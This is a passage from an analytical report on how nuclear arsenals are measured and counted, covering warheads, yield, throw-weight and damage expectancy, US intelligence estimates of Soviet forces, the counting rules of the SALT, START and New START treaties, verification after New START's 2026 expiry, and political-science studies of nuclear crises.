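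Levy concluded that the General Staff probably relied on destruction potential, partly by ruling out measures that did not fit Soviet officials' statements that parity arrived in the early 1970s and lasted through the decade. Measured by warhead numbers, parity came later than the officials had said. Equivalent TNT gave about the right date but then showed a growing Soviet lead. Changes to Soviet weapons also did not register as improvements in equivalent TNT, which fell from an average of 2.4 to 0.82 per warhead on land-based missiles between 1974 and 1980.

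This evidence is only suggestive. Levy had no target list with which to calculate destruction potential, the preferred measure, so it was never put through the test that the other measures failed. Soviet claims of parity may also have been diplomacy rather than the result of a formula. Levy acknowledged that nobody in the West knew exactly how the General Staff did its calculations. There was stronger evidence that it still used simple warhead counts, which Soviet writers thought inadequate but which were familiar and easy to calculate.

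In 1978, Santa Fe Corporation forecast that the Soviet lead in equivalent TNT would be 2.1 to 1 in 1986. Levy's figures show the lead peaking at 1.8 to 1 in 1984 and then shrinking. Every measure Levy calculated showed the Soviet position weakening relative to the American one after 1984, so the choice of measure did not affect the direction of change.

### The American stockpile in warheads and megatons

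The choice of measure can also affect how one country's arsenal appears to change over time. The US stockpile, for example, peaked in 1960 by yield but in 1967 by number of warheads. The table's yields and its 1960 warhead number come from the U.S. Department of Energy, and its warhead numbers for later years come from the department's *Stockpile Numbers* (2017).

| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) | Mean yield (kilotons) |
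| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,099 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 12,825 | 502 |
| 1964 | 29,463 | 16,944 | 575 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | 409 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 4,519 | 211 |
| 1993 | 11,511 | 2,647 | 230 |

Between the two peaks, the number of warheads rose by 68% and total yield fell by 38%. The change in EMT would lie between these figures. If every warhead had the mean yield for its year and the two-thirds power applied throughout, EMT would have dropped by about 13%. This estimate is rough because the real stockpile mixed very large weapons with very small ones.

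The number of warheads and their total yield sometimes moved in the same direction, as when both rose from 1962 to 1964. From 1967 to 1990 both fell, but yield fell by 65% and the number of warheads by only 32%. After the Cold War, between 1990 and 1993, the United States cut its warheads by 46% and its megatonnage by 41%, so the change in the count was a good guide to the change in total yield.

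Comparisons with the Soviet Union also depended on the measure. The National Academy of Sciences found that during the build-up the United States was six to ten years ahead in numbers of weapons. Yet American megatonnage declined from the mid-1960s and remained well below the Soviet total.

The U.S. government still reports its progress in reducing the nuclear stockpile by counting warheads. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Fact Sheet* (2021) gives a stockpile of 3,750 in September 2020, 88% below the 1967 peak. Total yield has fallen further, to an estimated 679 megatons in early 2026 according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which is 97% below the 1960 peak. Neither percentage accounts for the improved accuracy of the remaining weapons.

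### The missile gap and the throw-weight debate

The "missile gap" was mainly a mistaken estimate of the number of Soviet missiles. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and intelligence analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. By late 1961, satellite photographs had helped to show that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States was ahead, and it stayed ahead for years. By Levy's figures, it had 1,496 launchers for long-range ballistic missiles in 1966, and the Soviet Union had 411.

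Counting missiles was reasonable at the time because each one carried a single warhead. Weighting them by yield would not have justified the alarm either. According to the CIA, the American Titan II, which entered service in 1963, could deliver about twice the yield of any Soviet land-based missile until 1966. The original estimates needed better information about how many missiles existed.

Everyone agreed that Soviet missiles could lift more than American ones, so better information could not settle the argument about throw-weight. In the January 1976 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Paul Nitze, a former arms-control negotiator, argued that the important measure was the throw-weight each side would have left after a first exchange. His critics doubted that having more left would give the Soviet Union any real advantage. Jan Lodal, a former National Security Council official, replied in the April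 issue with "an alternative view".

Remaining throw-weight, or "residual potential", combined a static measure with a dynamic one. An analyst first had to simulate an attack, which introduced uncertainty, and then add up the throw-weight of the surviving missiles. But that total did not show how many targets the missiles could reach or whether they were accurate enough to destroy them. Both camps accepted that accuracy and yield also limited what a missile could do.

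Nitze's side had more influence on official analysis. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reports that US intelligence adopted measures of residual potential around 1976–77. This greatly changed the apparent balance. A 1978 estimate projected that in 1988 the Soviet Union would have about 1,250 missile silos and the United States 1,000, a ratio of 1.25 to 1. If each side suffered an attack with two warheads per silo, about 670 Soviet silos and 17 American ones would survive, a ratio of 39 to 1.

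Other critics, including Thomas Brown in the journal *Orbis* and Jeffrey Richelson in 1982, objected to any ranking of forces by static indicators. A static total depends only on what a country owns, whereas the result of an attack also depends on the targets, the defences and who fires first. In 1992, Levy reported almost universal agreement that static measures did not capture the real capability of a nuclear force. American analysts had come to prefer damage expectancy, which is the chance that a weapon survives until launch, works, gets past the defences and destroys its target, added up over a list of targets.

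Damage expectancy brought back a form of counting, because it gave every target the same value. Levy's example is two Soviet silos, one holding an SS-18 with ten accurate warheads and the other an SS-11 with a single, less accurate one. Destroying either silo counted the same, though the SS-18 would be a far greater loss for the Soviet Union.

### The window of vulnerability

After the throw-weight debate, the fear became more specific. In the late 1970s, Americans discussing the threat often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of US land-based missiles with only 210 of its own 1,400. The United States would not have comparable new missiles until the mid-to-late 1980s, and advocates of building them called the years in between a "window of vulnerability". They feared that Soviet leaders could use it to pressure the United States, even without attacking.

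This severity-weighted argument rested on a calculation of how many American silos Soviet warheads could destroy, rather than on how many warheads the Soviet Union had. Podvig checked the inputs to that calculation against Soviet records, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

| Quantity | US intelligence estimate | Soviet records, or Podvig's estimate from them |
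| --- | --- | --- |
| CEP of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles | 470 metres, later about 400 | 650–700 metres |
| CEP of the improved versions | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
| Strength of the hardest Soviet silos | 5,000 psi or more | 1,500 psi |
| Soviet land-based missiles left after a US first strike, late 1970s | About 650 | About 300 |
| Soviet land-based missile warheads, 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988 (forecast) | 6,200–6,500 (planned level) |

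The errors all exaggerated Soviet strength. Intelligence analysts overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which made American silos look easier to destroy. They also thought Soviet silos were harder than they were, which made Soviet missiles look more likely to survive. In 1979, about 40% of Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150 psi.

A modest error in estimating accuracy was enough to change the conclusion. Suppose the Soviet Union aimed two 500-kiloton warheads at each of 1,000 silos built to withstand 2,000 psi, and 85% of the warheads worked. By Santa Fe Corporation's formula for the chance of a kill, about 230 silos would survive if the warheads had a CEP of 250 metres. With the same number of warheads and the same yield, about 540 would survive if the CEP were 400 metres.

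The first of those results is close to what American officials were reading. A 1981 intelligence estimate held that a well-executed Soviet attack could destroy 75–80% of the silos for Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, and about 90% by the mid-1980s. In Podvig's reconstruction, the Soviet Union did not reach the capability claimed for 1981 until 1991, and then only barely. Podvig also writes that Soviet missiles could never destroy most of the Minuteman force, which is hard to reconcile with the 1991 date. But there is good support for the weaker claim that no such window existed in the years when Americans feared one.

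Simple counts did better here, at least for estimating existing forces. US intelligence knew how many missiles of each type the Soviet Union had deployed, because silos are easier to observe than a missile's accuracy. Forecasts of those counts were much worse. In 1974, the high projection was 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, more than twice the number the Soviet leadership had already planned.

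Even accurate figures on silo losses would have answered only part of the question. A 1980 intelligence estimate found that American submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles could destroy more than 70% of the Soviet Union's economic value. Supporters of the window argument replied that a president might not dare to order such an attack, because the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities. Calculating silo losses could not confirm this claim, because it was about how leaders behave under threat.

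The estimates still had consequences. Podvig writes that the prominence of the issue opened the way for an American build-up that included the MX land-based missile, the Trident II submarine missile and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. In 1983 a presidential commission judged a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible but recommended putting the MX into existing Minuteman silos.

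### Current totals and projections

Newspapers often take figures for the world's nuclear arsenals, such as the total of 12,187 warheads in early 2026, from the Federation of American Scientists or SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both sets of estimates, so neither set is an independent check on the other.

For some purposes, counting these warheads gives nearly the same answer as adding up their yield. Russia and the United States have 83% of the usable warheads and, by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's estimates, 81% of the yield. The official count of the American stockpile has also been steady. The War Zone's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* puts it at 3,748 warheads in September 2023, two fewer than in 2020. It also reports that the United States dismantled only 69 retired warheads in 2023, leaving roughly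 2,000 waiting to be dismantled.

Projections for China are harder to interpret because the number of warheads does not determine their total yield. The Pentagon has projected that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with about 620 in early 2026. A rise to 1,000 would be an increase of 61%. If the additional warheads averaged about 490 kilotons, the Monitor's estimate for the present ones, total yield would also grow by 61%. If they averaged 200 kilotons, it would grow by only 25%.

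### Two percentages that do not match

In October 2020 American officials used percentages to argue that New START was unfair to the United States. Marshall Billingslea, the US envoy for arms control, said the treaty constrained 92% of the American arsenal but 45% or less of the Russian one. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, repeated the figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Officials Give Confusing Comparisons Of US And Russian Nuclear Forces* (2020) describes an attempt to work out where they came from.

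The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, about 36% of Russia's estimated stockpile of 4,310 and 41% of the American stockpile of about 3,800. Counting every warhead that American long-range missiles and bombers could carry would bring the US share close to 92%, but the treaty did not allow the United States to deploy them all at once.

One calculation came close to both numbers. Dividing 1,550 by the sum of 1,550 reserve warheads and 2,000 Russian tactical (shorter-range) warheads gives 44%. Replacing the Russian tactical warheads with 150 American ones gives 91%. If officials did this, they left the deployed warheads out of the denominator, so the result was not a share of the arsenal.

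The officials may also have based their percentages on launchers. The United States had 800 strategic launchers under the treaty, which would be 92% of its arsenal if it had about 70 others, perhaps fighter-bombers. Russia had 764, which would be 45% if it had another 934. The officials had not explained their method when the Federation published its analysis, so outsiders could not check the claim. They also left out a comparison that favoured the United States, which had 675 deployed strategic launchers to Russia's 510.

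Billingslea's concern was legitimate, since the treaty did not limit Russia's tactical weapons and Russia had many more of them. He could have made that point with the numbers, about 2,000 against 150, instead of percentages.

### The case for counting warheads

Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, defends warhead numbers as a measure of danger. In *The Size and Characteristics of the Russian Nuclear Stockpile*, where his remarks appear with those of Trachtenberg (2024), he argues that the number of warheads determines how many targets a country can cover, how much damage it can expect to do, and whether it can overwhelm the enemy's defences.

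When targets are far apart, the number of warheads limits how many can be attacked, because each warhead can attack only one aim point, however large its yield. The CIA made the same observation in 1976, and added that the number of deliverable warheads became an important issue in the late 1960s, when governments were considering missile defences.

Russia's new Sarmat missile shows why the number of warheads matters as well as their yield. The Federation of American Scientists credits it with ten 500-kiloton warheads, but Russian state media have reported that it could carry up to 20 of various sizes. If the 20 were 125-kiloton warheads, the missile's total yield would halve, from 5 megatons to 2.5, and its equivalent megatonnage (EMT) would fall by about a fifth. It could still threaten twice as many separate targets, and a defender would have twice as many warheads to stop.

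The damage a country can expect to inflict depends on the yield, accuracy and reliability of its weapons as well as their number, so a country with more warheads would not necessarily destroy more.

Schneider also thinks that the Federation's estimates of Russian forces are too low. He called its 2023 total of 5,977 misleadingly precise and suggested that the true number might be about twice as high. The criticism of the precision is fair, because outside analysts cannot know the exact size of a secret stockpile. Schneider adds that the Federation has a motive to play down Russian strength because it opposes most American nuclear modernisation. But Schneider may have a motive to overstate it, since he favours modernisation and a larger Russian arsenal helps him argue for it.

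Schneider cited a 2017 news report that Russia would deploy 8,000 warheads by 2026. US Strategic Command's figure for March 2026 is about 4,600, much closer to the Federation's 4,400. Both figures could still omit secret weapons, but the lower estimates have held up better in this case.

The disputed warheads are mostly tactical, and some may be very small. Schneider cites reports of Russian weapons with yields of tens to hundreds of tons of TNT. If Russia had 3,000 more warheads of 100 tons each, its usable warheads would increase by 68%, from 4,400 to 7,400, but their total yield would increase by only 0.03%. Schneider worries that Russia might use such weapons in place of precise conventional strikes, which have gone badly for it in Ukraine. Total yield would barely reflect that danger, and a warhead count would reflect it only by treating each small weapon as equal to one that could destroy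 a city.

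## What can a treaty count and verify?

Analysts can weight warheads by estimated yield or accuracy, but governments that sign a treaty need limits they can check. Some of the properties that make a weapon dangerous are very hard to observe. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo, but not how many warheads are on the missile inside or their yield. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited launchers first, and warheads later, once they were willing to exchange data and let inspectors in.

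Negotiators cannot always see what they want to limit, so they use counting rules, which set how many weapons an observed object counts as. A counting rule can give the wrong number for a particular missile and still be useful, as long as both sides apply it the same way.

### Counting launchers from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. In both, each government promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", which Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, calls a polite way of saying spy satellites. Each also promised not to hide its weapons deliberately, though it could keep its existing construction practices. Neither agreement provided for inspections on the ground. Glaser (2022), in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*,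 quotes the arms-control scholar Allan Krass, who found it ironic that the two rivals had developed these techniques to assess threats and plan for war and now used them to agree on limits.

Silos were well suited to this kind of checking. According to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a US Minuteman silo was about 24 metres deep and almost 8 metres wide, and digging one produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Silos are still hard to hide. In 2021, several teams outside government used satellite images to find hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months.

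The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. That left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States could have up to 710 submarine launch tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, but to exceed their starting levels of 656 and 740, they had to dismantle one older launcher for each tube they added.

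When old launchers were traded for new ones, the agreement counted every launcher equally, whatever missile it held. Its one distinction by severity was a separate freeze on the number of heavy land-based missiles. American officials listed this among their gains in *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), because the Soviet SS-9 was the missile that worried them most.

It was hard to explain to the public why the Soviet Union could have more launchers. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that Marshall Wright, an official who handled relations with Congress, warned that the administration's defence of the unequal numbers would fail with all but the most sophisticated 5% of Americans. The administration had a better argument if it counted warheads, which the agreement did not limit. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, deputy to the national security adviser Henry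 Kissinger, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union.

### Growth outside the limits

Some officials saw the risk of leaving warheads out. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued for a ban on MIRVs and warned that leaving weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The agency also predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on its heavy missile by 1978.

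A Soviet heavy missile with eight warheads entered service in 1974. The table adds up the land-based missiles in the Soviet records that Podvig published. It omits older types, so its 1972 total is below the treaty figure of 1,618.

| Year | Soviet land-based missiles | Warheads on them | Warheads per missile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | 1,293 | 1,293 | 1.0 |
| 1977 | 1,416 | 3,836 | 2.7 |
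| 1984 | 1,398 | 6,450 | 4.6 |

Over these twelve years the number of missiles rose by 8%, while the number of warheads rose fivefold. Some of the missiles carried three warheads that could not be aimed separately. Counting each set of three as one warhead lowers the average per missile to 2.2 in 1977 and 4.3 in 1984, but the overall trend is similar.

The American increase came earlier. According to the 1972 briefing notes, MIRVs would increase the number of Minuteman warheads from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new launchers. By the mid-1970s, American land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads.

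A missile could carry more warheads but have less total yield. The Soviet R-36M heavy missile could carry either one 20-megaton warhead or eight smaller ones with a combined yield of 5.6 megatons. The eight-warhead version had 72% less yield but could attack eight targets instead of one, and a count of launchers would not show either difference.

Kieninger argues that the Interim Agreement spurred the arms race. It is difficult to say how much of the growth it caused, because the United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, four years before the agreement. Podvig traces the Soviet programme to an internal debate that began in the late 1960s about whether to build missiles that could survive an attack. Both countries would probably have built MIRVs anyway. But the agreement froze launchers, which made adding warheads the obvious way to expand, and Kissinger welcomed this. He told senators in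 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage, but he misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up.

The two governments soon tried to limit MIRVs. In November 1974 they agreed on a framework of 2,400 delivery vehicles for each side, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. This distinguished missiles with several warheads from those with one, but it counted a missile with three warheads the same as one with ten. The US Senate never ratified the resulting treaty, SALT II, but both countries observed it until 1986. They checked each other's compliance mainly with satellites and other intelligence.

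### Attributing warheads to missiles

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) limited each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. Inspectors did not have to count the warheads one by one. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains the method:

- Each side counted the other's launchers, by type.
- It assumed that every launcher held a missile.
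- It multiplied the number of missiles of each type by a number of warheads listed in a shared database.

The listed number was usually the most warheads anyone had tested on that type of missile. The SS-18, the Soviet heavy missile, counted as ten warheads, so a special limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles allowed 154 SS-18s, half the existing force.

This solved the main problem with SALT I, because adding warheads to a missile no longer escaped the limit. It also introduced errors, mostly overcounts. A silo counted as holding a fully loaded missile until its owner destroyed it in the prescribed way. The United States removed the last of its 50 Peacekeeper (MX) missiles in 2005 but left their silos intact. At ten warheads per missile, the American total still included 500 warheads for the removed missiles.

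A country could lower the listed number by removing warheads from all the missiles of one type at a base. The count would then be closer to what the missiles carried, but further from what they could carry if the country put the warheads back.

The rules undercounted the weapons bombers could carry. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry 16. A bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

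The next agreement, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, had no counting rules. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define "deployed". The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases and Russia left out its bomber weapons, so a total of 2,000 warheads would have covered different weapons for each side.

### Counting the warheads themselves

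New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. For missiles, the warhead limit applied to the number actually loaded. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* suggests that decades of experience with inspections had made both countries willing to accept checks they would probably have rejected during the Cold War.

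Inspectors still checked only a sample of missiles. Each side declared its totals twice a year and could inspect the other's deployed weapons ten times a year. On arrival, the inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried. They picked a missile at random and checked it against the list. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, told senators that the risk of discovery would deter cheating.

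The strength of that deterrent depends on the size of the violation. Suppose a country secretly adds warheads to 10% of its missiles, spread evenly among its bases. If the other side uses all ten inspections on missiles, its chance of picking at least one overloaded missile in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the country cheats on only 2% of its missiles, the chance is 18%. Inspectors would probably detect a large violation within a year or two, but a small one might last much longer. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, considers the whole regime far less effective than that of START I.

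The inspectors counted re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. Each added one to the total, whatever the yield of its warhead, and a missile's conventional warhead would have counted too.

New START's count of loaded warheads also left out the warheads a country could add. Kristensen estimated in 2010 that Russian missiles carried nearly as many warheads as they could hold, while American missiles had many empty spaces and the United States had a large reserve of warheads to fill them. If Russia and the United States each had 1,550 warheads under New START, their totals would be equal, but the United States could have expanded its deployed arsenal faster. START I's method would have counted most of those empty spaces as if they were filled.

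### One bomber, one warhead

Neither the United States nor Russia keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so inspectors looking inside would have found nothing to count. The United States proposed counting the weapons in storage at bomber bases. According to Kristensen, Russia refused because it did not want inspectors in the bunkers. Negotiators instead chose an arbitrary number, counting a B-52 as one nuclear weapon although it could carry up to 20.

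In 2011 Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads. Kristensen calculated in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that 76 of these were bombers counted as one warhead each, which left 1,461 warheads on missiles. Other ways of counting the bombers give very different totals.

| Warheads counted per bomber | Russian total, 2011 |
| --- | --- |
| None (the usual load from day to day) | 1,461 |
| One (New START) | 1,537 |
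| Eight (START I's number for Soviet bombers with cruise missiles) | 2,069 |
| Sixteen (the most that a Russian bomber can carry) | 2,677 |

New START's rule therefore counted 76 more warheads than Russia had loaded on its bombers on an ordinary day, and as many as 1,140 fewer than it could have loaded. The 1,140 is an upper limit, since some Russian bombers carry fewer than 16 weapons and Russia may not have had enough ready to fill them all. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) accepts that the rule can be read as overcounting or undercounting, depending on what "deployed" means.

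The Center was not very concerned about the undercount, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and their crews can be called back. American negotiators had favoured lenient rules for bombers for about 40 years for this reason. Assigning a low number to each bomber works as a rough severity weight by making weapons suited to a surprise attack count for more. It would be a poor measure of the damage a war could do, because a bomb destroys as much as a missile warhead of the same yield if both reach their targets.

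Kristensen was more critical, estimating in 2010 that the rule would leave out about 450 American warheads and 860 Russian ones. Because the rule counted each bomber as only one warhead, a country could also use more of its allowance for warheads on missiles, which are faster.

The American figures for 2011 contain errors in both directions. Of the 1,800 warheads the United States declared, the rule assigned 144 to bombers. Fewer than half of those bombers had a nuclear mission, and the rest counted only because they still had some nuclear equipment. Yet Kristensen thought there might be as many as 300 nuclear weapons at the bomber bases, about twice the number counted.

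### Limits on severity

A few agreements have limited severity directly, or used a unit that includes it. START I capped the total throw-weight of each side's ballistic missiles at 3,600 tonnes. As with warheads, the two governments assigned a value to each type of missile, and they shared radio data from flight tests so each could check how much the other's missiles lifted. The cap required the Soviet Union to give up nearly half its throw-weight, while the United States, which had smaller missiles, was already far below the cap.

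Under this cap, large missiles used up more of a country's allowance than small ones. An SS-18 had a throw-weight of about 8.8 tonnes. The 154 that START I allowed took up 38% of the throw-weight limit, 26% of the warhead limit and 10% of the limit on delivery vehicles. New START had no throw-weight limit, partly because its negotiators worried less than their predecessors about a surprise attack by heavy missiles.

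The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited yield directly by banning underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect the limit from 1976, although the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. It was meant to make new high-yield warheads harder to develop, but it did not stop countries from deploying them. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union began developing a new version of its heavy missile in 1983 and deployed it in 1988 with 800-kiloton warheads. Its designers may have used an older warhead design or tested a new one at reduced yield.

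Checking the limit meant estimating the yield of an explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists measure the magnitude, m, of the shock wave and convert it with a formula of the form

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y),

where Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the rock at and beneath the test site. For the main American site, in Nevada, commonly used values are 3.92 and 0.81. For the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, they are 4.45 and 0.75. The difference arises because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the wave.

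With these values, a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get a yield of about 460 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. American analysts corrected for the difference between the sites but disagreed about how much to correct. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists replied that the correction was too small.

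The US government preferred a method that required access to the site. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. The uncertainty was roughly 30%, compared with about a factor of two for the seismic estimates that officials were using. In 1988 each country tried the method on an explosion at the other's test site. A protocol signed in 1990 allowed on-site yield measurements for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.

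The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a unit called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is:

- 8 kilograms of plutonium,
- 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), or
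- 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

Dividing a country's stock by these amounts gives an approximate number of possible weapons. In June 2025, Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Iran still scored zero on a possession indicator. The same 265 kilograms in low-enriched power reactor fuel would have been 3.5 significant quantities, because that fuel takes much more work to turn into bomb material.

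The unit changes abruptly at 20% enrichment. A stock just above that level scores three times as much as one just below it with the same amount of uranium-235, though the extra work needed to make a bomb is almost the same. The amounts are also disputed. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer would need far less than the IAEA assumes. If 4 kilograms were enough, a stock of 80 kilograms could supply 20 bombs instead of 10. The unit also measures only whether a bomb is possible, not its yield.

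These cases suggest that a treaty can limit severity if there is something physical to measure, such as the weight a missile lifts, the shock from an explosion or the mass of a metal. Accuracy is harder to measure, because a country that observes another's missile tests may still misjudge how close to their targets the warheads land, as American estimates of Soviet missiles showed.

### After New START

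New START expired on 5 February 2026, but most of its verification had already ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020, and the exchange of data ended when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

Accounts differ on whether Russia stayed within the limits during those years. In January 2025 the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above them. A year later it still thought Russia had not significantly exceeded them, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Hours after the treaty expired, President Donald Trump said it was being "grossly violated". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of New START, reports a State Department finding that Russia had probably exceeded the limits more than once.

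The State Department's statements could all be correct if the breaches were small. The institute goes further and suggests that most Western estimates of Russia's nuclear arsenal may be thousands of weapons too low. Small breaches of a limit on deployed warheads are weak evidence for that, because most of the extra weapons would have to be in storage, which the treaty did not cover.

Governments can still count most launchers. Morić and Korda explain that satellite images can show silos, mobile launchers in their garrisons, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, and that radar satellites work at night and through cloud. It is harder to tell what is inside a launcher. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres show open submarine hatches but may not show whether the tubes hold missiles. Government satellites produce sharper images, and one that Trump posted in 2019 revealed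 that American satellites could resolve about 10 centimetres.

Now that New START has expired, the warheads on missiles are again hidden from view. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* describes several ways the United States could add warheads. Its 400 Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each but were designed for more. Thirty B-52s that now carry only conventional weapons could return to nuclear missions. Each of the 14 Ohio-class submarines has four launch tubes that the United States closed under New START. Reopening all 56 tubes and filling each with a missile carrying eight warheads would add 448. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that the US Navy began putting more missiles on some submarines within days of the treaty's expiry.

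The two governments have also lost their shared definitions. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) describes reports in February of an informal agreement to respect the old limits for six months, though the White House spokesperson, Karoline Leavitt, did not know of one. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Jeffrey Lewis pointed out that without a treaty each country can decide for itself what counts as a deployed strategic weapon. His example was Russia's Oreshnik missile, which Vladimir Putin can treat as intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits him. Lewis also expected American submarines to go to sea with more warheads without Russia being able to tell.

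### What a successor could count

Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits but replace inspections with satellites. A country would open chosen silos or submarine hatches when the other's satellite passed overhead, and mark its bombers and mobile launchers to make them easy to tell apart. Morić and Korda offer two ways to count warheads. The parties could assign a fixed number to each delivery vehicle, much as they did under START I, or they could uncover the top of a missile during a satellite pass so that the other side could count the re-entry vehicles. The second method would give only a maximum number of warheads, because a satellite could not distinguish a real warhead from a decoy.

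The paper admits that this would at first be less likely than inspections to catch a violation. Its advantage is that Russia might accept it. Smith wants a much stricter regime that would make it hard for a country to expand its forces suddenly.

Governments also disagree about which weapons and countries to include. American officials want a treaty to include China and cover Russia's tactical weapons, while Russia wants Britain and France included, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп выступил за переговоры России, Китая и США по вооружениям* (2026), China has more conventionally armed land-based missiles than Russia or the United States, so a three-way agreement might need a common system for counting nuclear and non-nuclear strategic weapons. Negotiators would then have to decide how many conventional missiles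 equal one nuclear missile, a question about severity that earlier treaties mostly avoided.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it, and their statement contains no limits on weapons (Global Times, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). China has always rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

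A voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, the same number as in New START, might suit China better. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) discusses this option and cites Lewis's view that China would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. Satellites could do much of the checking, though the Council warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. The ceiling would also have the same weakness as SALT I, since a country could put eight warheads on each of 700 missiles and still be within the limit, just like a country that put one on each.

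## Does the measure of a nuclear arsenal change findings about crises?

Like treaty negotiators, who count what inspectors can check, political scientists who study nuclear crises are limited by the data they can get. To compare confrontations over half a century, they need a figure for every country in every year, and few estimates of yield or accuracy are that complete. Most have used either the number of warheads or a simple indicator of whether a country has nuclear weapons. Some of their disagreements come from this choice, but several of the best known were between researchers who used the same warhead numbers and disagreed about statistics or history.

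### Studies of possession

In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states in which both sides, one side or neither had nuclear weapons. He found that war was much less likely between two nuclear states, but more likely when only one side had nuclear weapons. Also in 2009, Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo concluded that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing but had little effect on whether it fought.

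In 2015, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined earlier work implying that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other. An estimate that large is a warning sign, because if no nuclear pair in a dataset ever fought a war, a standard regression fits the data better as the estimated effect grows. The size of the estimate then means very little. Using methods they thought more suitable, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the risk of war. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars. Bell and Miller still measured nuclear capability by possession, so their different finding came from the statistical methods.

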